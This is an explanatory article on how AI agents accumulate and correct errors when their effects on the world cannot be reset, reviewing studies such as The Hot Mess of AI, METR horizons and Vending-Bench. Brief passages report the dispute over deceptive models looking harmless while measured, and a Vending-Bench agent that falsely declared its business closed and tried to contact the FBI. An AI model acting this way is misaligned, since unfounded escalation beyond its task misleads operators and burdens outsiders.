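# Error correction in AI agents whose state cannot be reset

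## Inconsistent failures and why averaging over runs needs a reset

Error correction in AI agents means preventing an agent's mistakes, or finding and repairing them, during a task. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next action. One attempt at a task is called a run, or in many papers a trajectory. Companies use agents to write software and handle customers' requests, and a single run can include hundreds of actions.

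A run changes the agent's own state, meaning its context (the text the model reads before each choice) and its memory. It also changes world state, meaning the files, account balances and inboxes that the agent's actions have altered. Clearing the agent's context and restarting it is easy, but undoing its changes to the world is often hard. For example, the agent cannot take back a mistaken email that a customer has already read.

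This would matter less if agents always made the same mistakes, since developers could then find them in testing. But a language model samples its text at random, so an agent given the same task repeatedly may fail only on some runs, which makes the failure inconsistent. The obvious remedy is ensembling, which means running the agent many times independently and combining the results so that chance errors cancel. This requires every run to start from the same state. Answering a question in writing again takes only computing time, but when an agent moves money, its first run changes the state in which its second run starts. Other remedies work within a single run. The agent can vote on individual steps, pass its actions through a check, save checkpoints, delay effects, or notice and repair errors afterwards. How much these methods can help depends on how much of the error is inconsistent.

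### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks. A fails each task 30% of the time, at random. B solves seven tasks every time and fails the other three every time. Both have an error rate of 30%, so a benchmark that reports only average success would give them the same score.

Splitting the error into bias and variance can. Score a successful run as 1 and a failed run as 0, call the score of one run y, and call its average over many runs p. The expected squared distance from a perfect score is then

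E[(1 − y)²] = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

or, in words, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part of the error that is the same in every run, and variance is the part that comes from differences between runs. For A, p is 0.7 on every task, which gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. For B, on each of its three hopeless tasks, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0.

Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that is variance:

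error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all tasks. It comes to 0.7 for A and 0 for B. With pass-or-fail scores the number has a concrete meaning. The error on a task is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio is the average success rate with each task weighted by how often the agent fails it. Pick one failed run at random, and error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh run of the same task would succeed. It tells an operator how much a retry could do, if a retry were possible.

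A second measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents in retail and airline settings, introduced it. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. From n runs of a task with c successes, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Agent A passes a given task eight times in a row with probability 0.7⁸, about 6%, but is almost certain to pass at least once in eight runs. For agent B, pass^8 and pass@8 are both 70%. A low pass^k with a high pass@k therefore suggests that success depends heavily on chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, interprets the gap this way.

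The formula pass^k = (pass^1)^k works for A because its runs are independent and its tasks equally hard. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that correlations between runs often cause deviations from this formula, and differences between tasks matter too. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a low-cost model succeeded on 29.6% of single trials of the τ-bench airline tasks and passed all five trials on 8.0% of tasks. If every trial had an independent 29.6% chance of success, the model would have passed all five on only about 0.2% of tasks. The model falls somewhere between A and B because it handles a few tasks reliably and many others inconsistently.

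### Variance in longer runs and larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how error-incoherence changes as models reason longer, take more actions and grow in size. They were studying AI risk, and wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by making different mistakes each time. Sohl-Dickstein, the team's senior member, had earlier conjectured in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

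They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly downloadable Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They added the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to compare models of different sizes. All of these models are now several generations old. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge) and a set about a model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. Only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, involved an agent in the sense used here. Its 500 tasks are real software problems, and the models worked on them in a loop with a command line, for at most 250 messages and one hour per task.

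Every question or task got at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU these came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three draws for each set. In a check with 100 samples from o3-mini, the averages settled at around 30, though the values for single questions did not necessarily do so. On SWE-bench the team ran each model 30 times on every task and recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) passed. The decomposition there is the one worked out above for A and B, with unit tests in the place of tasks. For multiple-choice questions the main analysis used a logarithmic error instead:

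E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the right answer, f is one sample's probabilities for the options, and f̄ is the normalised geometric mean of f over all samples. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the right answer falls, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. A version using the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities, gave similar patterns.

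In their clearest result, Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by average reasoning length and found that error-incoherence rose from the short groups to the long ones, across the models and types of task. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions, steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest, and more gently for o4-mini, which started higher. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the team also split the samples of each question at their median length, and the runs of each SWE-bench task at their median number of actions. The longer half again had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy hardly differed between the halves. On SWE-bench, then, the longer runs failed about as many tests as the shorter ones, but which tests they failed varied more from run to run.

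Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest group, it stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, but on hard questions bias shrank faster. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, while Llama 3 showed no such rise. The team also trained small models, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In these models too, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The paper also includes a survey about 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models, in which people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent, but people's impressions of coherence are poor evidence about repeated runs.

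Commercial models offer a reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model may reason before it answers. On GPQA, higher budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence that accompanied spontaneously long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues suspect that higher budgets help because models backtrack and correct themselves more, but the companies do not publish how the budgets work.

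### Ensembling, and the reset it needs

For the ensembling test, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for each option. They averaged E of these answers to form an ensemble of size E. To measure bias and variance, they compared ten ensembles that shared no samples, which allowed sizes of up to 32. In theory, the average of E independent draws has 1/E of the variance of a single draw and the same expected value. As predicted, variance fell as 1/E, bias under the Brier score stayed the same, and error-incoherence fell with the variance.

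Agent A's error on a task is 0.30, made up of 0.09 of squared bias and 0.21 of variance. If the tasks were questions whose answers could be averaged, averaging seven runs would cut the variance to 0.03, the error to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.7 to 0.25. A majority vote can do better than averaging. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of nine runs of A would be wrong about 10% of the time. Neither method would reduce agent B's error, however many runs were used.

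Hägele and colleagues write in the paper that ensembling is "impractical for action loops in the world, since state can typically not be reset". They expect other error-correction techniques to reduce incoherence too. In their online summary, they say more cautiously that ensembling may be impractical where actions are irreversible.

They did not test the expectation about other techniques. The closest they came was counting how often the word "Wait" occurred in the reasoning of Qwen3 models, as a possible sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use was associated with higher error-incoherence. They also did not test ensembling on an agent. They tested it on GPQA, where answering a question changes nothing outside the model, so nothing had to be reset between runs. SWE-bench would have been a harder but feasible test,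 because a benchmark can give each run a fresh copy of the software.

Averaging over runs requires each run to start from the same state, which an agent often cannot restore outside a benchmark. If a customer-service agent handles the same refund request five times and pays the right sum in three of the runs, the majority is right, but money has still left the account five times. Action sequences also cannot be averaged like probabilities over four options. Somebody has to choose one run and discard the rest, which works only if the discarded runs left no effects behind. Retrying after a visible failure does not solve the problem either, because a failure may not be visible. The airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* broke company policy without triggering any tool error. In deployment such an agent runs once, and the operator cannot tell from its record which outcome it produced.

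### Criticism of the measure

Critics first objected to the word "incoherence". RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, although it is almost never wrong. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the measure describes the make-up of the error and not its amount, apologised for sloppy passages in the team's blog post and revised it. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence", while the later version uses "error-incoherence". The new name answers the complaint about language, but an operator still needs to know the total error as well as the fraction that is variance, because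 that fraction can be 0.9 both for an agent that fails half its runs and for one that fails one in a thousand.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the original data and found a more serious defect. With single-letter answers, the geometric mean in the logarithmic version puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. When that answer is right, the bias term vanishes and all the remaining error counts as variance. The ratio is therefore 1.000 for a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine, but 0.125 for one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine. Over a set of questions, the ratio rises towards 1 as accuracy improves, even if the model changes its answers less often. They argue that this alone could produce the reported trend with size.

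They then computed four other measures on the same three model families:

- the spread of the answers (their entropy)
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample departs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model errs on questions it usually gets right

All four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. Larger models are therefore more consistent, and the reported rise in error-incoherence is weak evidence against this.

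Switching to squared error does not remove the difficulty. For a single pass-or-fail task, the ratio equals the success rate, so an agent that fails every task 1% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99. That is the correct probability that a fresh run would have fixed a given failure, but it is a misleading measure of how erratic the agent is.

The result on length is better supported. Accuracy mostly falls on questions that need longer reasoning, so the defect that Graham and colleagues describe should lower error-incoherence on those questions, but it rose. Sohl-Dickstein called this relationship "extremely robust" and the one with size complex, which is fair. Its cause is less certain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it could come from the questions rather than the models, because on many questions a short plausible argument can justify only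 one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. Splitting the samples at the median does not rule this out. The correlation holds even if this explanation is right, so it can still predict where inconsistent failures will be concentrated, but it does not show that making an agent reason less would make it more consistent.

A single ratio also combines failures that have different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up a fact that was one tool call away, or weigh two conflicting rules differently from run to run. All three may add to variance, but they need different fixes. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate mechanisms, so their data don't show how much each contributes. Repeating the instruction just before the decisive action could partly separate them, because any failure that disappears was probably caused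 by lost context.

The sharpest dispute is over goals. Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM objects that a small model's consistent errors, which come from a lack of ability, are not evidence about a capable model with the wrong aims, and that a deceptive model would look harmless while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive model consistently brings about an unwanted outcome and would therefore show up as bias. That is true if the test covers the outcome the model is after, but multiple-choice science questions do not. Variation also need not be a fault. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. The experiments support few conclusions about the goals of future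 systems, but repeated runs can settle the narrower question of whether present agents fail in the same way twice.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

The closest study to a replication on 2026 models uses a different measure and does not test agents. Graham and colleagues put 175 short, clear questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5, and sampled 20 answers to each question. A judging model grouped the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The test is lenient because the questions were chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a contradiction, but the results suggest that recent models rarely contradict themselves on short tasks.

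On longer tasks with tools, however, the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three valid attempts. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, Kimi on 29, and Astra on eight. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work beyond fixing reported bugs, scores for passing at least one of three trials were two to three times as high as scores for passing all three.

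A small experiment in *ARIA* (2026) is consistent with the finding on length. The paper describes an agent that tests cars' entertainment and navigation systems, and includes five runs of each of six scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scenarios of one to three navigation steps ended the same way every time, while those of more than seven steps varied. Most of the variation came from runs that broke off with an error, for instance at the step limit; runs that reached a verdict agreed with each other. Six scenarios are too few to establish a trend, but the source of the variation matters because a run that visibly breaks off is easier to handle than one that finishes with the wrong result.

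An agent can act differently across runs and still reach the same outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore distinguishes outcome consistency (whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar actions each time). The two are loosely related. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared 8,000 runs of four models and found that all four varied their behaviour on identical inputs, and that more varied behaviour was associated with wrong answers. After controlling for question difficulty, the link remained clear for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, and absent for Claude, which was consistently right on 68% of the tasks and so left little variation to study.

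Some agents resemble B more than A. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), overall pass rates were stable across three full runs with each of three models, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. But 21 or 22 tasks changed outcome between runs for two of the models, compared with only seven for the third. Most of the third model's remaining failures were the same in every run, so even a perfect reset would not help with them.

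## How errors build up over a long run

An agent has more chances to fail on a long task than on a short one. In the simplest model, a run is a chain of t steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the run, so the chance of success is p^t. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

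Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find the horizon, the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, that length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. A gain in step accuracy that looks negligible on a short test can therefore multiply the length of task an agent can finish.

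In this model every failure is inconsistent, because a fresh run always has the same chance p^t of succeeding. But that chance shrinks as the task grows, so a fresh run helps less. At 500 steps nearly all runs fail, so almost all the candidates in a vote would be failures. Very long tasks therefore need a way to handle errors within the run, even where a reset is possible.

### The half-life account

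Steps are hard to count in real work, since one step could be a single command or a whole program. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which is the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. If so, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

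This version of p^t doesn't depend on how anyone divides the task into steps, and its predictions can be checked. An agent's 80% horizon, the longest task it completes 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its half-life, or 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its half-life. A constant rate would also suggest that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that, across models, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant rate predicts that it would be about three times shorter.

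In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and λ sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore seemed less likely to fail per minute once they had got through the early part of a task.

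That conclusion doesn't follow, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes within a task. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant rate applied to all tasks, it would succeed on about 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them the easier kind. The combined curve therefore shows a falling failure rate, even though the rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

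Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, two successes in a row are as likely as one success on a task twice as long, because squaring e^(−rt) gives e^(−2rt). This stays true when tasks of different difficulty are mixed, provided the mix is the same at every length. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than for one. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría on METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 and a rising failure rate.

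Zhao found no model with a clearly falling rate in METR's repeated runs. The estimates suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, the result depends on the source of the human times: nine of ten leading models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The estimates also assume that runs of a task are independent. Rather than a rising rate, a k above 1 could mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent.

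METR's data therefore don't fit one constant rate for all tasks, and they don't show whether the rate rises or falls within a task. This matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but their estimates of the task length for 99% success differ by a factor of 20.

Experiments that deliberately lengthen a task address the question more directly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) collected 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on four artificial kinds of task. The p^t curve, which assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Only one kind of task needed real tool calls, and in it agents followed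 a hidden chain of links. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, added subtasks to web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, and ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times on each set. Average success held up at first, then dropped sharply at a task length that varied by domain. Neither study measured how often the same task changed outcome between runs, and the models are no longer current. Still, the falling step accuracy and the sudden drops are hard to reconcile with a constant p.

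### Correction without a reset

The chain model also assumes that nothing is ever put right. A small illustration shows how much changes when some errors are. Let x be the distance between the current state of the work and where it should be, such as the gap between an agent's ledger and the true balance. At each step the agent corrects a fraction c of the gap and adds a new random error with mean 0 and variance 1:

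x(t+1) = (1 − c)·x(t) + noise

The variance V of x, taken over many runs, then follows V(t+1) = (1 − c)²·V(t) + 1. Without correction (c = 0), it grows by 1 at every step and reaches 100 after 100 steps. With c = 0.1, it levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3. The correction works within a single run, without restarting it.

If each step also has a 0.1% chance of an error that nobody can undo, the chance that a run of 1,000 steps avoids all such errors is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This chance does not depend on c.

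| Share of the gap corrected per step | Variance after 100 steps | Variance after 1,000 steps | 1,000-step runs with no irreversible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 44 | 50 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 37% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to a real agent, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values. Even weak feedback keeps repairable errors within bounds, while irreversible errors have to be prevented. For 99% of the 1,000-step runs to avoid irreversible errors, their rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 steps to about one in 100,000.

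Correction also limits the gap caused by bias, but doesn't remove it. If every step pushes the work off course by the same amount b, the average gap grows without limit when c is 0 and settles at b/c otherwise. All of this assumes the agent can see the gap. An agent that misreads the balance by $50 will steer towards one that is off by $50, and stronger correction will only get it there faster.

### When errors grow with the square of the length

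Before language-model agents existed, researchers had drawn a similar distinction in imitation learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. After one slip, the learner may be in a situation that its training examples never covered, such as a car halfway off the road, and may keep making mistakes until the end of the run.

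Suppose a run has T steps and the learner, while on course, has a chance ε of slipping at each one. A slip at step t can make every step from there on wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps. Weighting by ε and summing over all steps gives at most εT(T+1)/2 expected wrong steps, so the expected number can grow with the square of the run's length. With ε = 0.001, a learner that never recovers spends about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200. If it could get back on course within three steps, counting the slip itself, the figures would be about 0.3 and 0.6, so doubling the length would only double the number of wrong steps.

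Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) showed how to get the linear growth in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner continues training on those examples. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it.

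The value of u depends on how easily mistakes in the task can be corrected. If an expert could correct any mistake in a few steps, u is small and total loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, T. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is about as large as T and total loss again grows with the square of T, however well the learner was trained. Training an agent on its own mistakes teaches it to recover where recovery is possible, but does not let it undo an irreversible action such as sending a payment.

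The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the 2011 result to language-model agents, on the grounds that an early mistake changes the situations in which the agent makes later decisions. This is an argument by analogy, and the bounds describe only the worst case. An agent may handle unfamiliar situations much better than that.

### Past mistakes that cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues tested whether an agent's own mistakes make it perform worse. They wanted a task that required no planning or knowledge, so that any failure had to come from carrying out the plan. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

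The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion on 100 versions of the task. The models were not allowed to reason before answering. Each version used different numbers, so the results show average accuracy but not how much repeated runs of the same version vary. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the versions within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

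When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, they stayed almost perfect over long runs. Accuracy slipped when they also had to keep a running total, and fell much further when they had to do all three. Larger models lasted clearly longer, but accuracy per turn fell during the run for all of them. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall doesn't come from counting one old mistake repeatedly.

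There were two likely causes. The models might have been struggling with the length of the text, or the mistakes in it might have been causing new ones. To separate these, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length explained part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

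Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but they also got worse as the team added errors to it. The suggested explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. In the correction model, this corresponds to a negative c. With c = −0.01, each gap grows by 1% per step, and the variance after 100 steps is about 314, compared with 100 when c = 0.

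Other studies have found the same tendency on other tasks. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance fell by 10% to 42% when the conversation contained one wrong answer from the model, and by 24% to 62% when it contained five. It fell even though the researchers had picked those wrong answers at random. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

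The running-sum task has no tools and no choice of actions, so it leaves out most of what an agent does. Sinha and colleagues therefore searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that deciding which steps in such runs were wrong takes judgement, so the experiment with artificial histories is the stronger evidence.

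### Four remedies

Sinha and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where reinforcement learning has trained them to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 then stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Merely asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The training may have made the thinking models less inclined to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

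Thinking also raised the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without reasoning, whereas in thinking mode Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. Those models date from 2025. The result is encouraging for current agents, which usually reason before they act, but the scoring does not penalize errors carried over from earlier turns. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total gets full marks for the turn, and the total stays wrong. In the correction model, thinking raised c from below zero to about zero, which stops old errors from causing new ones but does not repair them.

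**Shorter context.** The team next let Gemma 3 12B see only the most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it ran before failing, presumably because fewer of its mistakes were in view. A shorter history works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But on Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made success fall more steeply as tasks got longer. He suggests that the models could no longer rely on their earlier work. Cutting the history seems to be safe only when what remains fully describes the current state.

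An agent's history must describe the state of its environment truthfully, even when that state contains an error. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 runs in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had just entered a wrong value. They restored each run to that point, varied only the history, and let one of the two models continue. With the history unchanged, the model got 50% of the next few entries right. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, lowered this to 44%. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

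A second experiment varied both whether an agent's write to a database had taken effect and whether the agent's history recorded it as a success or a failure. When the write had not taken effect, recording it as a success rather than a failure cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had taken effect, recording it as a success raised the share from 38% to 49%. Both experiments measured average success in situations the team chose, so the figures don't show how often such mismatches occur in practice. They do show the risk of removing mistakes from an agent's context after its actions have changed the world, because the agent loses its evidence of an error that is still there.

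**Prompts to self-verify.** Sinha and colleagues also told the models to check their previous total on every turn, and to recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking produced so much text that they ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. The same unreliable model was doing the checking, and the check was as long and error-prone as the task.

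Giving the model correct information from outside works much better. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, on keeping a numbered record over hundreds of steps. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval altered one of its past answers so that the count was too high by 10, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When Serval also put the true count before each new message, the model returned to the correct number within one or two steps in all 20 runs. Serval already knew the true count, but an agent at work would have to look it up, for example by reading the account balance instead of relying on its own notes.

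A reminder should be short as well as correct, because extra text can cause errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before each step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, though the model's handling of individual records hardly changed.

Sinha and colleagues also tested majority voting. They had Gemma 3 12B produce several answers on every turn and kept the most common one, setting the number of samples so that voting used as much text as step-by-step reasoning. Voting brought only a marginal gain, far less than reasoning did, probably because the model generates every sample from the same history. Mistakes in that history would push all the samples towards the same kind of error, so adding more samples wouldn't cancel it.

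### Repeated runs that drift apart

If an agent's small errors accumulate uncorrected, runs that begin identically should end very differently. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides an early example. An agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. It orders stock by email, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a fee of $2 a day. None of these tasks is difficult on its own. Each model had five runs under the same conditions, so the results show variation as well as the average.

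Every model had runs that went wrong and seldom recovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218, more than twice the $844 of the one person who tried the task. But only three of its five runs made money, and the worst ended at $476, less than it had started with. The average for o3-mini was $907, and its worst run ended at $369.

The shortest Sonnet run shows how that can happen. The agent assumed an order had arrived before it had, so it could not stock the machine. It concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming off its balance. The agent could easily have repaired the original mistake by waiting for the goods, which were on their way, and checking again. Instead, it ruined the run by basing each decision on the wrong belief without testing it.

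Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the moment the agent's context filled up, so lack of memory is probably not the main cause. Some of the spread in net worth may also come from the business itself, because a run that does well early has more money to invest later. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full simulated year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Each model still gets five runs, but the headline score is their average, which does not show how much the runs differ, as with agents A and B.

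## Which state can be restored and which cannot

Feedback during a run can keep repairable errors small, but it does nothing about errors that nobody can undo. Anyone who gives an agent access to files, email or money therefore needs to know which of its actions they could undo.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied users who change their instructions halfway through a task, so that the agent has to give up some of its work. According to the paper, a developer can always return agent state to an earlier point by cutting the later text from the model's context, but world state can be restored only as far as the agent's past actions allow. Restoring only the agent state can backfire. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents do worse when their history leaves out a mistake that has not been undone in the world.

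### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo their effect on the world.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | Nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Compensable | A new action that offsets the first | Booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee; sending an email and then a correction |
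| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data; a settled payment |

If new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done, the class determines how much is lost in correcting it. By definition, there is no loss in the first class, usually a small one in the second and an unavoidable one in the third. In the fourth, the agent can no longer fully meet the new instructions. A more capable model may avoid a bad action, but once the action has happened, only better tools can make it easier to undo, for instance when a booking service adds a way to cancel.

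The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that belong to the first two classes. It concludes that an agent with a ratio of 0.9 should take, on average, at least 10 actions with unavoidable costs in a 100-step run. That holds only if the agent uses the tools outside those two classes at least in proportion to their number. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for paying has a ratio of 0.9 even if it reads 99 times and pays once.

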